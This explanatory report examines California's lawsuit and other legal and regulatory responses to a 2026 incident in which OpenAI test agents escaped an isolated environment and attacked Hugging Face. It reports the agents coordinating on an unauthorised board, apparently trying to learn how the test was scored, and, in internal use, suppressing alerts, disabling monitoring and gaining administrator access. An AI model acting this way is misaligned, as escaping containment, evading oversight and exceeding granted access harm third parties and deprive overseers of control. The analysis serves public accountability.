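On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that month that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment.

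American bank regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks. An examiner who is there every week can notice when a bank's practices change, and regulators rotate examiners to keep them from growing too close to the people they supervise. An AI company that lets evaluators work inside it because of a voluntary pledge can send them away, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

Embedded evaluators are well placed to detect dangers that arise before a model's release, when there is no system card to read. An evaluator with live access to OpenAI's monitoring in July could have asked why nobody was watching the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The question would have helped the public only if OpenAI had acted on it or the evaluator had been free to tell someone else. Embedded evaluators should therefore be able to report a serious danger to a regulator without the company's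 permission.

### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes.

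A company that signed the accord and then hired a weak auditor would not be breaking any law. The accord also has no shared, legally binding safety standard, so an auditor might check only whether a company had followed the controls it chose. Such an audit would reveal carelessness but would miss controls that were too weak.

The accord could still matter in court. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had confirmed the safety of its testing, but the auditor had looked only at paperwork, a state could argue that the company had misled them. California's case against OpenAI relies on this kind of argument.

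### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. Agents running on those models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to the Associated Press.

The attack lasted about two and a half days. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

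OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. If that is right, an outsider with access to the records might have had time to prevent the attack.

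### From a subpoena to a lawsuit

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 after the company accepted a binding agreement on security. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by POLITICO.

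By early September 2026, Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the attack. At the end of that month, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, an order to hand over evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena can require much more information than SB 53's routine reports.

The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI gave it public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages the company had sent to outsiders about some of the incidents. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Both accounts could be true, since a company can brief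 officials often and still withhold the documents they want.

Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. NPR reports that California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If a court agreed, that would cast doubt on OpenAI's reliance on its staff to report problems.

The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The table compares these claims with a claim under SB 53 that OpenAI broke its own framework.

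| | Breach of a framework | Misleading statements | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What California has to show | The framework required something that OpenAI didn't do | OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public | OpenAI's conduct unreasonably harms or threatens a community or a considerable number of people |
| Effect of vague wording | Usually helps the company | Can hurt the company if readers took the words to promise more than it did | Little |
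| What the state can seek | Up to $1 million per violation | A court order, the return of money and up to $2,500 per violation | A court order to end the danger |

The unfair-competition law covers "unlawful" and "unfair" conduct as well as fraudulent statements. IBTimes UK reports that California also uses it to challenge the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

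The penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once for each of the two named defendants, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead found that a statement had deceived a million Californian customers and counted each customer as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. In an unrelated complaint against Hyundai, the California Attorney General's Office described penalties for each act of unfair competition as mandatory, so a court that found violations would have to impose some penalty, though it could set a low one.

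### The assurances California calls misleading

The complaint accuses OpenAI of giving the public false confidence in how it develops and tests its models. The California Attorney General's Office challenges assurances that:

- OpenAI had appropriate safeguards in place throughout development;
- it monitored its models robustly;
- its sandboxes were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and doing damage;
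- it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight.

California alleges that OpenAI removed or left out safeguards when it trained and experimented with models, and went ahead with tests despite evidence that it couldn't contain them. A customer who saw ChatGPT refuse to help with a cyberattack could easily assume that OpenAI took similar precautions with its experimental models.

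Some of California's evidence comes from OpenAI. After the attack, the company admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR. In early October, it reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. To show that an earlier statement was misleading, California would have to connect this weakness to what OpenAI was telling people while the weakness existed.

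The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Outsiders who hadn't seen those policies could hardly have made that accusation. In a case about misleading statements, an internal rule can show what the company thought adequate oversight required.

### More than 80 losses of control

The complaint cites more than 80 losses of control, a figure California says came from OpenAI. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

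The figure's meaning is less clear. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that these aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have involved an agent that did nothing more serious than look up an answer on the internet.

OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. California disputes this and points to an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June, according to Myrow. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI could publish a list of the date, target, damage and time to detection of each incident, with the technical details removed. This would be far more informative than the total number of incidents.

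### Why a misleading statement may be easier to prove

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous" in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. To find a breach, a court would have to decide what the rule meant, whether the model had triggered it and whether OpenAI's safeguards met it. OpenAI wrote the rule and holds most of the evidence on the other two points.

When a court decides whether a statement was misleading, it considers what an ordinary member of the public would have understood and whether that impression was likely to deceive them. Suppose a company assured people that its tests took place under "constant oversight", and later explained that it had meant daily checks of a sample of agents. That explanation could be a good defence if the phrase were a technical rule in a framework, but it is a poor one if most people would have taken the phrase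 to mean that someone, or some system, was always watching.

The unfair-competition law also doesn't require California to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on its statements. SB 53's ban on misleading statements is narrower and has a good-faith defence. The older law also covers assurances about ordinary hacking, which would never meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

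The claim still has weaknesses. OpenAI could argue that phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" are too general for anyone to rely on. It could also point to its warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which the California Attorney General's Office says it has been making for nearly a decade, so a court may doubt that the public thought OpenAI's models harmless. California's best evidence would be a specific statement by OpenAI, such as a claim that it monitored every agent, together with a record from the same week showing that it didn't.

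A victory on this claim alone could lead companies to say less about their safety practices, or to add so many qualifications that nobody could rely on what they say. SB 53 limits this by requiring companies to publish frameworks, but it can't make those frameworks precise.

### The nuisance claim

The nuisance claim concerns OpenAI's conduct, so the company couldn't have avoided it by saying nothing. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that unsafe tests could harm companies, public bodies and ordinary people online more than they benefit society.

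California has used nuisance law, usually associated with blocked roads and polluted rivers, against dangerous products too. In 2017 a state appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The comparison helps California only up to a point, because lead paint was already in people's houses, while much of the harm that worries Bonta, such as attacks on power grids and hospitals, hasn't happened.

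OpenAI can reasonably argue that society needs companies to test dangerous models, because otherwise nobody would find out what the models can do. California answers that OpenAI could have run the tests behind stronger barriers and monitored them properly. The court would then have to decide how much protection is enough, a question that SB 53 leaves to developers. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho explains in Myrow's report that a judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring and adopt other safeguards. Such an order would set a minimum standard for OpenAI, although the legislature hasn't set one for the industry.

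### OpenAI's response

OpenAI mainly argues in public that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory shares. It also points to the safeguards and reports it has added since July.

The first point has some merit, since NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But the argument may also help California. If every major laboratory knew that agents could misbehave in this way, OpenAI will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the attack. A similar failure at a competitor also wouldn't make OpenAI's statements about its own testing true.

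The changes since July are more relevant to what a court should order now. If OpenAI can show that it monitors and contains its agents, a judge may see less need for an injunction, but the company could still owe penalties for what it did and said earlier. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

### The other cases and the federal inquiry

Four advocacy groups are seeking a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok, in a complaint dated four days before California's. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same law as Bonta's suit but makes a different argument, using the companies' alarming statements against them. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and an admission in the documents for Anthropic's share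 sale that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe involving AI.

California accuses OpenAI of making its testing sound safer than it was. The advocacy groups largely accept the companies' warnings and argue that continuing despite them is unlawful. Their argument may make company lawyers nervous about frank risk reports. A court could ease that concern by treating a warning as a reason to examine a company's safeguards rather than as proof that they are inadequate.

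Eight states had already sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design seriously endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it. These cases concern a product already in use, but here too the states are comparing a company's safety claims with its conduct.

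The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating the whole industry. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. Myrow says it followed the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. If Axios is right, the FTC had wider concerns about these companies from the start.

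| Proceeding | Target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's lawsuit | OpenAI | Filed on 16 November; no ruling |
| Advocacy groups' lawsuit | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Complaint dated 12 November; no reported ruling |
| Eight states' lawsuits | OpenAI | Filed on 14 October; no reported ruling |
| Fifteen states' demand over the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | The states have told OpenAI to preserve its records |
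| FTC inquiry | The AI industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Open; such inquiries can take years |

California's lawsuit could produce the fullest account of the attack. Ho expects that discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence, might establish exactly what happened. Lawyers could obtain test logs and internal messages and question OpenAI's staff under oath. But much of this evidence might stay confidential until a trial, and Myrow notes that the case could settle first. To protect the public's interest in the facts, Bonta could refuse to settle unless OpenAI publishes an account of all the incidents, including what it knew about each one and when.
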